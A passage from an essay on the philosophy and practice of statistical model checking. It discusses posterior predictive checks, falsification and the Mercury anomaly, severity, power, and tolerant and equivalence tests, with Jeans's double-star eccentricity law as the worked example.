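|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 |
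| 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 |

The 83 orbits happen to fall in the row where the two agree. Elsewhere the check moves P towards the middle of its range, so a true power law would give a P below 0.05 in only about 3.3% of samples, and a false one would also be rejected less often. Jeans's law has no exponent to fit, so its P stays at 0.79.

The statisticians M. J. Bayarri and James Berger argued in 2000 that this makes posterior predictive checks too weak, and they proposed two repairs. The first, the partial posterior predictive p-value, removes the feature's contribution from the data before fitting the model. They divide the likelihood by the probability of the feature:

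$$\pi_{\text{partial}}(\theta) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(t \mid \theta)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here t is the observed value of the feature and π(θ) is the prior. If t is Newcomb's smallest measurement, this is almost the same as fitting the model to the other 65 measurements. The standard deviation then falls from 10.7 to about 6.2, because the outlier had inflated the spread we used to judge it. The probability of a value as low as −44 drops from 1 in 2 million to about 2 in 10^15.

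For their second repair, the conditional predictive p-value, they fit the parameters using only an estimate chosen to carry as little information as possible about the feature. If the model is true, both kinds of p-value are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples, as an ordinary p-value should be.

The first repair also shows when a check cannot test the model. If we try to check Newcomb's average after removing everything it tells us about the mean, only a flat prior for the mean remains, and we cannot calculate a P. That failure is more informative than a P of 0.5. For the instrument that read 50, removing the only reading leaves the physicist's prior, so the repaired check becomes Box's. The ordinary posterior predictive check gives that reading a P of 0.36.

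Gelman does not consider using the data twice a fault. If P is 0.5 for the average, he takes this to mean that the model automatically fits the average, which is true and worth knowing. This seems a good answer for someone exploring how a model fails, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count the 0.5 as a success.

### Rejecting a model with a graph

In practice, Gelman and Shalizi prefer plots to P values. One of their examples is a study by Gelman and Gary King of how redrawing electoral districts in American states affects partisan bias, the extent to which the districts favour one party. Gelman and King began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. If this were right, the redistricted states and the others would lie along parallel lines on a plot of bias after an election year against bias before it.

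Past bias predicted later bias much more strongly without redistricting than with it, contrary to the first model's assumption of equal slopes. Gelman and King then let the slopes differ and concluded that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party the bias had favored. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the graph falsified the first model before anyone had specified the second.

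Briggs (2018) objects in *Broccoli Reduces the Risk of Splenetic Fever!* to calling any probability model "falsified", because improbable data are still possible. Gelman and Shalizi concede this familiar point. They differ from Briggs mainly over what to call the inference, which he considers inductive.

It is harder to say whether the graph involved no alternative. Someone who draws two lines on a plot will notice if their slopes differ, but might not notice that results from neighbouring states are related. The psychologist John Kruschke argued that interpreting a check is itself inference, in which the visual system may do something like Bayesian reasoning. He would have the analyst build an explicit, larger model that allows for the suspected misfit, and estimate its parameters.

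In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede that Kruschke may be right about this. They also accept Mayo's complaint that they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. Richard Morey and colleagues wanted to keep the relative probabilities of competing models alongside the checks. Gelman and Shalizi resist this because those probabilities can depend heavily on details of the priors that barely affect the estimates within each model.

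### Neptune and Mercury

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, argues the opposite, that a theory fails only in comparison with a rival. On his account, it is falsified when a Bayes factor reduces its probability to almost nothing relative to the rival's. His examples are two planets whose orbits did not match the predictions of Newton's law of gravitation.

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They proposed an unseen planet rather than a fault in Newton's law, and Johann Galle found Neptune in 1846. Costa compares two models of the errors in the predicted positions. The first treats them as noise alone, and the second adds the pattern that a planet in a certain place would cause, with an unknown strength. The Bayes factor for the planet is the reciprocal of Lovric's formula for a normal mean. In it, z measures how closely the errors follow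 the predicted pattern, in standard errors, and w grows with the range of strengths the prior allows and with the precision of the data. If w is 100, the Bayes factor is about 24,000 to 1 for the planet when z is 5, and about 6 to 1 against it when z is 1.

Costa concludes that the anomaly did not threaten Newton's law because a better explanation existed within the theory. But both of his models assume Newton's law, so the Bayes factor between them, which is evidence for a planet, can't favour Newton's law over a different law of gravitation.

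The second case does compare two laws. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly around the Sun, by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts from the known planets. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Costa gives Vulcan's effect a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds, and assumes a measurement error of 0.5. Einstein's general relativity predicts the extra 43 arcseconds with nothing to adjust, so the data favour it over Newton's law with Vulcan by about 400 to 1.

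Astronomers also searched for Vulcan and never found it. Costa treats their failure as a second measurement of its effect, with a result of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. This shrinks the range of effects that Vulcan could plausibly have to a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the Bayes factor for Einstein rises to about 7 × 10^17. (Costa prints 6 × 10^17.)

The calculation is persuasive about Einstein, but it undermines the claim that Newton's theory needed a rival to fail. On Costa's figures, 43 arcseconds lies 8.8 standard deviations from what Newton's law with Vulcan predicts. The probability of a gap that large under that model is about 1 in 10^18, and astronomers could have calculated it without Einstein. Gelman and Shalizi use Mercury as an example of this. Together with other anomalies, such as the failure of classical physics to explain the photoelectric effect, Mercury's orbit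 showed that Newtonian physics was in trouble before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Costa could reply that the gap matters only because we can imagine something that would explain it. But that explanation can be very vague. Suppose an unknown cause, which the searches for Vulcan could not have detected, adds an effect with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds. The data favour this hypothesis over Newton with Vulcan by nearly 2 × 10^15 to 1. So even a Bayesian who insists on an alternative could have rejected the Newtonian model by using one that explains almost nothing.

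Part of the dispute is over what "reject" means. Astronomers kept using Newton's law for decades after they discovered the anomaly in 1859, and it would have been foolish to stop while they had nothing better. The lack of a better theory is a reason to keep using the current one, even if one thinks it is false as it stands.

### Did Popper require a better theory?

Costa presents his account as completing Popper's. He says Popper thought a theory could be rejected only when a better rival was available, and cites Popper's later books for this, without page references or quotations.

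Popper's most direct statement on the matter is in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and there he does not require a rival theory. He asks only for a reproducible effect and a falsifying hypothesis that describes it, which can be very modest. To refute "all ravens are black", it is enough to establish that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo, which is not a theory of ravens. For Mercury, the falsifying hypothesis would be that its orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds more than known bodies can explain.

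Popper comes closer to Costa in a footnote he added later. He says that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready ("up our sleeves"), since most falsifying experiments are designed to decide between two. But he says only that this happens "in most cases" and does not require it, and he speaks of the urgency of replacing a hypothesis that has already been falsified.

The stronger requirement comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that no theory is falsified before a better one emerges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his methodology a "radical revision" of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

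Popper's chapter does fit Costa's contrast between the two planets. Popper allowed scientists to protect a theory with an extra hypothesis if this made the theory easier to test. The Neptune hypothesis did so, because astronomers could work out where to point their telescopes. The Vulcan hypothesis did too, but the searches failed. Popper's rule therefore separates the cases without a Bayes factor, although it doesn't measure how badly Vulcan failed.

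### The best model on the list

An astronomer who only compares models with each other can end up with a bad one and no warning. In *Frequentist tests for Bayesian models*, Lucy (2015) describes how astronomers compare two hypotheses, discard the weaker, and then compare the survivor with the next on the list until one remains. If the list did not include the right hypothesis, the last survivor is only the best of the wrong ones. The astronomer cannot then compare it with the hypothesis that it is false, because nobody can calculate the likelihood of that catch-all hypothesis.

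For example, the even spread beat Jeans's law on the full catalogue of double stars but still fitted very badly. Lucy quotes a textbook's remark that "sensible Bayesians usually fall back to p-value tail statistics" when they need to know whether a model is wrong.

Lucy's test averages chi-squared over the posterior. If the model is linear in its parameters, the errors are normal and the prior is flat, this average exceeds the smallest possible chi-squared by exactly the number of parameters. Subtracting that number gives the ordinary chi-squared test, so its p-value is not pulled towards 0.5. In a simulated example, Lucy fits the path of a star with one unseen companion when it really has two. As the second companion's effect grows, the average rises until the astronomer would have to give up the assumption of a single companion.

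With an informative prior, the test can also detect a conflict between the prior and the data. Lucy simulated pairs of experiments, each measuring the same quantity 100 times, and used the result of the first as the prior for the second. When he added a bias of one standard deviation to every measurement in the first, the test at the 0.05 level detected the conflict in only about half of the pairs. This is a poor result, because the two averages would typically differ by seven standard errors, and comparing them directly would almost always reveal the conflict. Lucy recognised that a more powerful test must exist, and later developed one.

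Lucy treats a small P as a reason to look for a fault in the data, the prior or the hypothesis. If P is not small, astronomers can present their conclusions "with increased confidence".

### What a passed check is worth

Gelman and Shalizi are more cautious. A high P means only that the feature would be unsurprising if the model were true. Whether a high P is evidence that the model is useful depends on how easily a false model would have done as well. They say that when severe tests fail to find a particular fault, our inferences about the corresponding aspect of the world become more credible. They don't conclude that the model is true, a possibility they had ruled out before looking at the data.

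Costa holds that passing a check supports a model only to the extent that its rivals made the result less probable. He would therefore agree with Gelman and Shalizi that the check on Newcomb's average is no evidence for the normal model, because every set of data passes it and passing has a probability of 1 under any model. But if a model passed a demanding check with no rival in view, Gelman and Shalizi would count that in its favor and Costa would not.

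Even a demanding check can detect only faults that make the data differ from what the model predicts. Without its two outliers, Newcomb's sample looks normally distributed, and the fitted model puts the true value between 26.5 and 29.0 with 95% probability. R Documentation's *Simon Newcomb's Measurements for the Speed of Light* gives the accepted value on the same scale as 33.0. Something had probably shortened all his times by a similar amount, and a simulation that reproduced his 64 remaining values perfectly would reproduce that error too.

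## When passing a test counts for a model: power, severity and tolerance

No measurements could have made the normal model fail the check on Newcomb's average, so passing it was no evidence for the model. Other tests are harder to pass, by an amount that depends on how the model might be wrong and how much data the tester has.

### The power of the double-star test

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the model when a stated alternative is true. In his first letter to *Nature*, Karl Pearson wrote that small samples cannot distinguish a normal curve from a rectangle, a distribution that is flat between two limits. He thought that telling them apart took more than 100 observations. Inman describes this as an investigation of what we now call power.

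Even with 100 observations, a chi-squared test can fail to reject a wrong model most of the time. Suppose we test for a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, using ten bands that are equally probable under that distribution. If the data actually come from a uniform distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, a test at the 0.05 level rejects the normal distribution in only about a third of samples of 100. It takes about 270 observations to reject it 80% of the time.

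To do the same for Jeans's law, we need to measure how far the true shares of the five bands are from the predicted ones. If p is the predicted share of a band and q its true share, a convenient measure is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum \frac{(q-p)^2}{p}}$$

D is the root mean square relative error. If every share were a tenth too high or too low, D would be 10%. With n stars, chi-squared averages about 4 + nD², compared with 4 when the law is true.

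| True distribution of eccentricities | D | Chance of rejecting Jeans's law with 83 stars | Stars needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 74% | over 99% | under 30 |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 | 29% | 53% | 145 |
| Power law with exponent 1.8 | 10% | 10% | 1,200 |
| Power law with exponent 1.95 | 2.4% | 5% | 21,000 |

If eccentricities were evenly spread, the test on the 83 stars would almost certainly have rejected Jeans's law, so the good fit is strong evidence against an even spread. But a law with an exponent of 1.8 would pass the same test 90% of the time, and Jeans's law would pass it 95% of the time, so the fit hardly helps us choose between those two.

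These figures again assume that Jeans did not choose his cut at 0.6 to improve the fit.

Neyman recommended this kind of calculation in papers from the 1950s, which *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) brings back to attention. Criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Neyman called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a reliable test had failed to reject it. If the test had little chance of detecting an important error, its failure to reject was not "anything like a confirmation". If that chance was above 0.95, the failure to reject could count as confirmation. He also accused Fisher of moving too automatically from a large P to confirmation. By Neyman's standard, the 83 stars confirm that eccentricities are not evenly spread, but do not confirm that the exponent is above 1.5.

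Low power also weakens a famous example of Popper's. He admired Einstein for risking refutation at the eclipse of 1919, but Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, argues that a failure to see starlight bend would not have refuted Einstein, because the instruments could easily have missed so small an effect. Einstein predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, and Newton's theory predicted 0.87. The measurement on Principe had a standard error of 0.45. To reject Newton's value at the 0.05 level, the astronomers there needed a result above about 1.61, which they had only a 62% chance of getting if Einstein was right. Their result was 1.61, almost exactly at that threshold. The expedition to Sobral in Brazil measured 1.98 with a standard error of 0.18, which put its result more than six standard errors above Newton's value.

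Tests of statistical assumptions raise the same problem. Mayo distinguishes omnibus tests, which check for many kinds of violation, from tests focused on one kind. An omnibus test may be so insensitive that passing it is very little evidence that the assumptions hold, but failing such a test does show that something is wrong. Passing a focused test is better evidence, but only that the kind of violation it checks for is absent.

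### Severity

A tester can calculate power before collecting any data, so power is the same for a model that barely passes and one that passes easily. Mayo and Spanos use the actual result instead. They say a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. They compare this to a student's very high score on a difficult exam, which is good evidence that the student knows the material if someone who did not know it would almost never score so high.

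Their main example is a test of whether a mean, such as the concentration of lead in blood, is at most 12. Individual measurements are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and there are 100 of them, so the sample average has a standard error of 0.2. The test rejects at the 0.025 level if the average is above about 12.4. If it is lower, the severity of the claim that the true mean μ is no more than some value μ₁ is

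$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu \le \mu_1) = \Pr\left(Z > \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_1}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here x̄ is the sample average, σ/√n is its standard error, and Z is a standard normal variable. The formula gives the probability of an average higher than the one observed if the true mean were μ₁. A larger true mean would make that probability higher.

| Claim | Severity if the average is 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
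|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at most 12.1 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mean is at most 12.2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Mean is at most 12.4 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mean is at most 12.6 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

All three averages pass the test, and its power to detect a mean of 12.2 is 0.17 in every case. But an average of 12.3 is poor evidence that the mean is at most 12.1, because the average would be 12.3 or lower 84% of the time if the mean were exactly 12.1. The same result is good evidence that the mean is at most 12.6.

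Severity also limits what we can conclude from a rejection. Suppose the sample average is 1.96 standard errors above 12, just enough to reject. The claim that the mean exceeds 12.2 then has a severity of 0.93 with 25 measurements, 0.83 with 100 and 0.48 with 400. (Mayo and Spanos print similar figures for 12.1, but the figures match 12.2.) A barely significant result therefore indicates a smaller departure when the sample is larger.

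A claim reaches a severity of 0.95 when its bound is an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence limit, so the calculation is not new. Mayo and Spanos object that a confidence interval does not distinguish between the values inside it, even though the evidence against some of them is much stronger than against others.

### Why the exact law does not pass severely

We can apply the same idea to the double stars by asking how often chi-squared would exceed 1.69 if the true shares differed from Jeans's law by a given D.

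| Claim about the true shares | Severity |
|---|---|
| D is below 30% | 0.99 |
| D is below 21% | 0.95 |
| D is below 15% | 0.90 |
| D is below 10% | 0.85 |
| D is zero | 0.79 |

The last figure is P. If the exponent were 1.99, Jeans's law would be false, but the fit would still be worse than the observed one about 79% of the time, just as it would if the law were exactly true. Because the probability is the same in both cases, it cannot be evidence that the law is exactly true.

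An exact hypothesis that fits extremely well could still satisfy the literal definition of severity. Mendel's laws would score 0.99997 on Fisher's total, and that closeness made Fisher suspicious. Mayo avoids this result by first auditing the assumptions behind the calculation, and by drawing conclusions only about the size of a departure, never about exact values. Genin likewise holds in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* that nobody can severely test whether a coin is precisely fair.

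A fit that is close by luck also raises the severities in the other rows of the table. If chi-squared had been below 0.71, as it is in 5% of samples when the law is true, even the claim that D is below 1% would have had a severity above 0.95. It is safer to choose the claim in advance and check that the test has reasonable power to establish it.

### Objections from likelihood and Bayes

A likelihoodist will say that severity is based on the wrong probabilities. The claim that D is below 10% has a fairly high severity, 0.85, but a fit as close as Jeans's occurs 21% of the time if his law is true and 15% of the time if D is 10%. Given the counts, the likelihood ratio for an exponent of 2 over one of 1.8 is only 1.35 to 1. Severity also depends on the probabilities of results that nobody observed, which was Jeffreys's complaint about P.

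Mayo and Spanos reject comparisons between two isolated values as artificial, and require the hypothesis and its alternative together to cover every possible value. Suppose the average in the blood test is 12.4, just enough to reject a mean of 12. The data favour 12 over 13 by about 12 to 1, so a critic may object that the test rejects the better-supported hypothesis. But the rejection is no reason to believe in a mean of 13, because the claim that the mean exceeds 13 has a severity of about 0.001, compared with 0.98 for the claim that it exceeds 12. This answers the critic's example but does not help with the double stars, where the test hardly discriminates between the two exponents and a severity of 0.85 overstates the evidence.

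Bayesians object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose only one student in 1,000 has mastered the material, and the exam is passed by 95% of those who have mastered it and 5% of those who haven't. A student who passes then has only about a 2% chance of having mastered it. Mayo and Spanos reply that severity, a property of the whole test procedure, measures how well the test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

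Both sides seem right about their own question. A college that knows the one-in-1,000 figure should use it when admitting students. But scientists rarely know what proportion of laws like Jeans's are true, and an astronomer can say how hard the test was without knowing it. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) tries to combine the two by calling a test severe enough only if it can raise a claim from its prior probability to a chosen level of reliability. For a pass to make the student's mastery 95% probable, students who know the material would have to be about 19,000 times as likely to pass as those who don't, but they are only 19 times as likely.

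The two approaches also lead to different conclusions from large samples. A million tosses with 500,980 heads favoured a fair coin by 117 to 1 over a coin whose bias could be anything. For the same result, the claim that the chance of heads exceeds 0.5 has a severity of 0.975, and the claim that it is below 0.502 has nearly the same severity. Mayo and Spanos would conclude that the coin is very slightly biased, while a Bayesian using the flat alternative would conclude that it is probably fair, though the difference would not matter for most purposes.

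*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), a restatement of Mayo's view, holds that only someone who uses error probabilities can be a severe tester. That seems too strong, because Gelman and Shalizi, who are Bayesians, also use checks on simulated data to assess whether a faulty model would have been detected.

### What a good fit has to rule out

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler applied similar reasoning to whole theories in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). Psychologists often supported a theory by adjusting its free parameters until it fit the data closely. Roberts and Pashler objected that a close fit does not show which results the theory rules out. A flexible theory might have fit any plausible result, in which case fitting the actual one does not count in its favor.

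The data also have to be precise. Suppose a theory predicts that a score will be between 40 and 60, and the measured average is 50. If the margin of error is 2, the result rules out most of what the theory forbids. If the margin is 30, the true score could be 25 or 75, so the agreement is little evidence for the theory. Even a sharp prediction confirmed by precise data gives a theory little support if every other plausible theory makes the same prediction. Roberts and Pashler said they knew of no case in which a psychological theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress.

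Jeans's law does well on the first point. It has no free parameters, and of the 2.2 million ways to divide 83 stars among the five bands, only about 2% would pass the chi-squared test at the 0.05 level. Many of the divisions that fail were never likely, but an even spread was a serious possibility, and several later catalogues are closer to it than to Jeans's law. The law does less well on precision, because 83 stars are too few to exclude exponents some way from 2.

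### Models that are known to be false

Most statistical models are false in some small way, and a sufficiently powerful test will reject them all. Berkson made this point in 1938. He did not believe that a normal curve ever describes real measurements exactly, so with 200,000 measurements he expected a tiny P value, however useful the curve was in practice. So far we have treated a test as better if it is more likely to detect an error, but if we already know that it will reject the model, we learn nothing when it does.

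In the last row of the first table, for example, if the true exponent were 1.95, a test with 83 stars would not detect the difference, but one with 21,000 would usually reject the law, even though the law would describe the orbits equally well in both cases. The useful question is whether the law is close enough, which requires a tolerance, the largest departure we are willing to treat as unimportant.

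One way to use a tolerance is to reject the model only if the data show that the departure exceeds it. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) study these "tolerant" tests in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, with particle physics in mind. Physicists test the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, by comparing real collisions with simulations they know contain small errors. An ordinary test with enough data would detect those errors and make them look like new physics.

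For the double stars, suppose we set the tolerance at 10%. With 20,000 stars, the tolerant test would reject Jeans's law only if chi-squared exceeded about 250, compared with 9.5 for the ordinary test. If the exponent were 1.95, chi-squared would typically be about 15, so the ordinary test would reject the law and the tolerant test would keep it.

Another statistic sometimes works better than chi-squared for this purpose. Kania and colleagues consider many noisy measurements whose true values should all be zero, and measure the departure from zero as the sum of their absolute values. When no tolerance is allowed, the sum of the squared measurements and the sum of their absolute values both detect departures about as well as any test can. But the sum of absolute values can tolerate much larger errors in the model before it loses power, roughly ten times larger with 10,000 measurements.

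A tolerant test avoids rejecting a useful model over trivial errors, but passing it doesn't show that the model is close to the truth. With data on only a few stars, almost any law would pass.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can give positive evidence that a model is close enough by reversing the usual hypotheses. The tester assumes that the departure is at least as large as the tolerance and tries to reject that assumption. These tests first became common in drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works much like an established one.

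Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, argues that most so-called goodness-of-fit tests are really tests for lack of fit. People usually use them to try to establish a model, for instance to justify a method that assumes normal data, but the tests can only provide evidence against it. A common remedy is to raise the significance level from 0.05 to 0.10 and accept the model if it still passes. Wellek objects that this does not control the risk of accepting a bad model. In the double-star example, raising the level would increase the chance of detecting an exponent of 1.8 only from 10% to 17%.

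Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the same two reasons for reversing the hypotheses: a model may pass an ordinary test because the test is weak, and with enough data no model passes. In an equivalence test, a small sample makes it harder to declare a good fit, and a large sample makes it easier if the model is close.

For the 83 stars, if D were 21%, chi-squared would average about 7.7 and would be 1.69 or lower only about 5% of the time. We can therefore reject, at the 0.05 level, the hypothesis that D is 21% or more, but not the hypothesis that it is 20%. Rejecting the first hypothesis supports the same claim that had a severity of 0.95, that D is below 21%. We can report the smallest tolerance at which the test would succeed, instead of a result for a single tolerance. *Testing equivalence to binary generalized linear models with application to logistic regression*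 (2026) does this for a different kind of model.

A tolerance of 21% is generous. It excludes an even spread, which is 74% away, but includes power laws with exponents from about 1.6 to 2.5. Jeans was also somewhat lucky to get a figure that low. Even if his law were exactly true, he would have needed a tolerance of 39% to have an 80% chance of demonstrating closeness with 83 stars. For the same chance with a tolerance of 10%, he would have needed nearly 1,300 stars.

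Wellek's main test is for individual measurements rather than counts in bands. Let F₀(x) be the proportion of observations that the model predicts below x. He supposes that the true proportion is F₀(x) raised to some power θ, so that θ = 1 means a perfect fit. For Jeans's law, F₀ is (e/0.6)², and the alternatives are all the other power laws. The estimate of θ from n observations is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{-n}{\sum \ln F_0(x_i)}$$

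If we tolerate a gap of up to 0.10 between the true and predicted cumulative curves, the exponent has to be between about 1.52 and 2.63. With 50 observations, the test succeeds if the estimate of θ is between 0.96 and 1.07. With 100, the range widens to 0.90–1.12. Jeans's banded counts give an exponent of about 1.97, so θ is about 0.985, which would fall within the range at either sample size.

However, this estimate depends on the data only through the average of ln F₀. If all 83 orbits had an eccentricity of 0.364, the estimate would be exactly 1 and the test would indicate an excellent fit. Heinrich found the same flaw in using maximum likelihood to measure fit. Wellek acknowledges that the test assumes the true distribution belongs to the chosen family. If the orbits follow a power law, passing the test is evidence that the exponent is near 2, but passing is not evidence that the orbits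 follow a power law.

The test also needs far more data when the model has parameters to estimate. Wellek simulated 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a tolerated gap of 0.15, the test established that they fitted this particular curve, but not that they came from some normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. He found that establishing the latter 80% of the time would take several thousand observations. Buchanan-Wollaston's scientist, who wanted to know whether a population was normal, would seldom have had enough data for a positive answer.

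### Who sets the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on the model's intended use. Pearson said in 1935 that how good a fit is depends on its purpose. An astronomer who simulates star clusters could vary the starting eccentricities, find out how large a change would seriously alter the predicted number of mergers, and use that as the tolerance. Particle physicists can estimate a tolerance from the known errors of their simulations. Regulations sometimes set the tolerance for clinical trials.

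When nobody has a suitable figure, Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest tolerance that gives the test a stated power, such as 80%, if the model is correct. For the double stars, this is the 39% calculated above, and with 8,300 stars it would be 3.9%. The method is useful for planning because it shows what a sample of a given size can establish, but it does not show whether a departure as large as the tolerance matters. An exponent of 1.5 would count as close to 2 with 83 stars but not with 8,300, though its consequences for a star cluster would be the same.

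The tester also has to choose how to measure the departure. For counts in bands, Wellek uses the straight-line distance between the true and predicted shares, without dividing by the predicted shares. By that measure, the smallest tolerance the 83 stars can support is about 0.115. A law with an exponent of 1.5 is 0.112 away, so it counts as close. By the relative measure it is 29% away, which is outside the 21% limit. Dividing by the predicted share gives more weight to the sparse band of nearly circular orbits, where the two laws differ most. Astronomers have to judge whether those orbits deserve the extra weight.

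Many equivalence tests, including Wellek's for banded counts, use a normal approximation to the distribution of the estimated distance. Liu and Gandy found in simulations that such tests can pass a model too often when the tolerance is close to zero. Their proposed alternative, which resamples the data, kept the error rate under control but had less power.

### Testing without a question of truth

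Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2018) defend ordinary tests on different grounds in *Significance testing without truth*. They accept that many useful models are obviously false before anyone collects data, but argue that a test need only determine whether the gap between the model and the data is larger than chance would produce. This does not require deciding whether the model, or any alternative, is true.

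They therefore test the fitted model itself, including its estimated parameters. For the double stars, this would be a power law with an exponent of 1.97, the value that fits best. An astronomer would plot and use this curve, though nobody thinks the true exponent is exactly 1.97. A computer draws many samples from the fitted model, fits a new exponent to each, and records how far each sample lies from its own fitted curve. P is the proportion of samples that lie at least as far from their curves as the real data lie from theirs. For the 83 orbits, P is about 0.64, the same as in the ordinary chi-squared test with one fitted parameter.

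A P of this size helps someone decide whether to look for a better formula. The gaps between the curve and the counts are no larger than chance would produce, so these orbits give no reason to add another term. This use of the test is close to Pearson's idea of a graduation, and it explains why someone would test a model that everyone knows is an approximation.

It doesn't answer Berkson's objection, however, because the result still depends on the sample size. It also doesn't show that the model is close enough to use. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, to people who want to know what is true or what to do. If the true exponent were 1.95 and astronomers had 21,000 orbits, the kind of test Perkins and colleagues use would probably show that the data are inconsistent with Jeans's exponent of 2. An equivalence test with a tolerance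 of 10% would show that the law is close enough. Both results would be correct, because the departure would be real but small.
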